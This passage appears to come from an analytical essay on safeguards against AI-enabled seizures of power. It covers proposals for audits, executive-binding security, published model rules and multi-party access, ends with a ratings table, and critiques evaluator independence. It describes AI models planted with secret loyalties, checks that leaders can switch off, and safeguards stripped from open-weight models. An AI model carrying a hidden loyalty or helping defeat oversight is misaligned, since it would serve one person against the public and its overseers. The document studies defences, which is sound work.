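They also propose that the government test companies' defences by attacking them. They cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks and infrastructure. One or two AI companies would volunteer first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Forethought wants similar exercises to include an attempt to insert a secret loyalty, which would test companies' audits as well as their security defences.

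### Rules that bind executives

According to Banerjee and Aarne, ordinary security works badly against senior leaders because they can often override the controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the people who review their conduct. Forethought concludes that security must hold against even the most senior insiders. It suggests logging all use of models that lack safeguards, requiring several people to approve access to them, or not training such models at all.

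Stix and colleagues propose that a company set up a technical team to monitor its own use of AI and a board to oversee decisions about internal deployment. Staff would get different levels of access according to need, and the company would give government agencies information about a system before using it internally. This disclosure would be the most important safeguard against a malicious chief executive, who could fill the team and the board with allies but could not take back information the government already had.

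Published rules for model behaviour could also help. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such rules. Forethought would add requirements that AI systems obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and refuse to help executives undermine their board's oversight. If the rules worked, AI would also resist helping an executive who had used it to replace reluctant engineers.

Writing such rules is difficult because honest safety researchers sometimes plant hidden behaviour in test models to practise finding it. Forethought suggests allowing this work but logging it and checking it against the requester's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it. Whoever controls training can also produce a model that doesn't follow the published rules, so auditors need to check that models follow them. The rules would not hold back a small group with an open-weight model, since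 users can remove its safeguards.

The last proposal is to give several independent parties access to the most powerful systems. Forethought wants board members, many employees, auditors and officials from more than one branch of government to have the same access as the chief executive. They could then use equally capable AI to look for secret loyalties. Armed forces would buy from several developers, and their autonomous weapons would have a separate off-switch under human control.

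Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft and careless use, which could help a small outside group. Forethought would therefore restrict military capabilities to a few government bodies and let defenders use hacking capabilities before anyone else. This seems a sensible compromise, although every restriction gives somebody the power to decide who gets access.

### Leaders who can dismiss their overseers

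All these checks are weaker if the person they are meant to restrain can remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

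Gyges is right that a company can cancel the check, but the conclusion goes too far, because the check may still find something first. Removing well-known evaluators would also warn the public. The criticism is best read as an argument for making access compulsory, which Amodei now supports. The law could also require evaluators to tell a regulator as soon as a company restricts or ends their access.

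Forethought replies that one person can't remove every safeguard. It recommends government oversight, contracts that give both a company and a government the right to veto a dangerous project, and limits, built into the system by the company, on how the government can use it. Forethought adds that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards that make success look unlikely could prevent an attempt.

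If a company has five independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one exposes it is 83 per cent. If the chief executive can switch off four of them, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Adding more checks that the executive can switch off would not change that figure, but adding a second check outside the executive's control would raise it to 51 per cent.

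A head of state is harder to restrain, because a president may appoint the inspectors and command the armed forces. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several officials be required to approve major orders. It also suggests that courts might be able to veto unlawful orders. These rules depend on courts and a legislature that the president doesn't control. In a dictatorship, the remaining outside checks are other states, defectors and limits on the supply of chips.

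The following ratings are judgements, not measurements. They assume that each safeguard works as its supporters intend, which few of them do yet.

| Safeguard | Chief executive | Single insider | Small outside group | State | In place by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or power to block | Some | Little | Little, except by stopping open releases | None at home | Proposed in the United States |
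| Waiting period | Some, with inspection | Some, with inspection | None | None | Anthropic's 14-day trial |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | High, until dismissed | High | None directly | Little | Voluntary and recent |
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | Little | Little | Little | Some, against foreign states | Export controls only |
| Whistleblower protection | Some | Little | Little | Little | Partly, in California |
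| Treaty with verification | Little | None | Little | Some | No |
| Approval by several people | Little, if the executive picks them | High | None | Little | Varies by company |
| Tamper-proof records | Some | High | None | Little | Underdeveloped |
| Training-data checks | Little | Some | Some, against tampering | Some, against foreign tampering | Underdeveloped |
| Security that binds executives | High, if outsiders enforce it | High | Some, by preventing theft | Little | Underdeveloped |
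| Published rules of behaviour | Some, with audits | Some | Little | Little | At OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Access for several parties | High | Some | Could help the group | Some, in a democracy | In small part |
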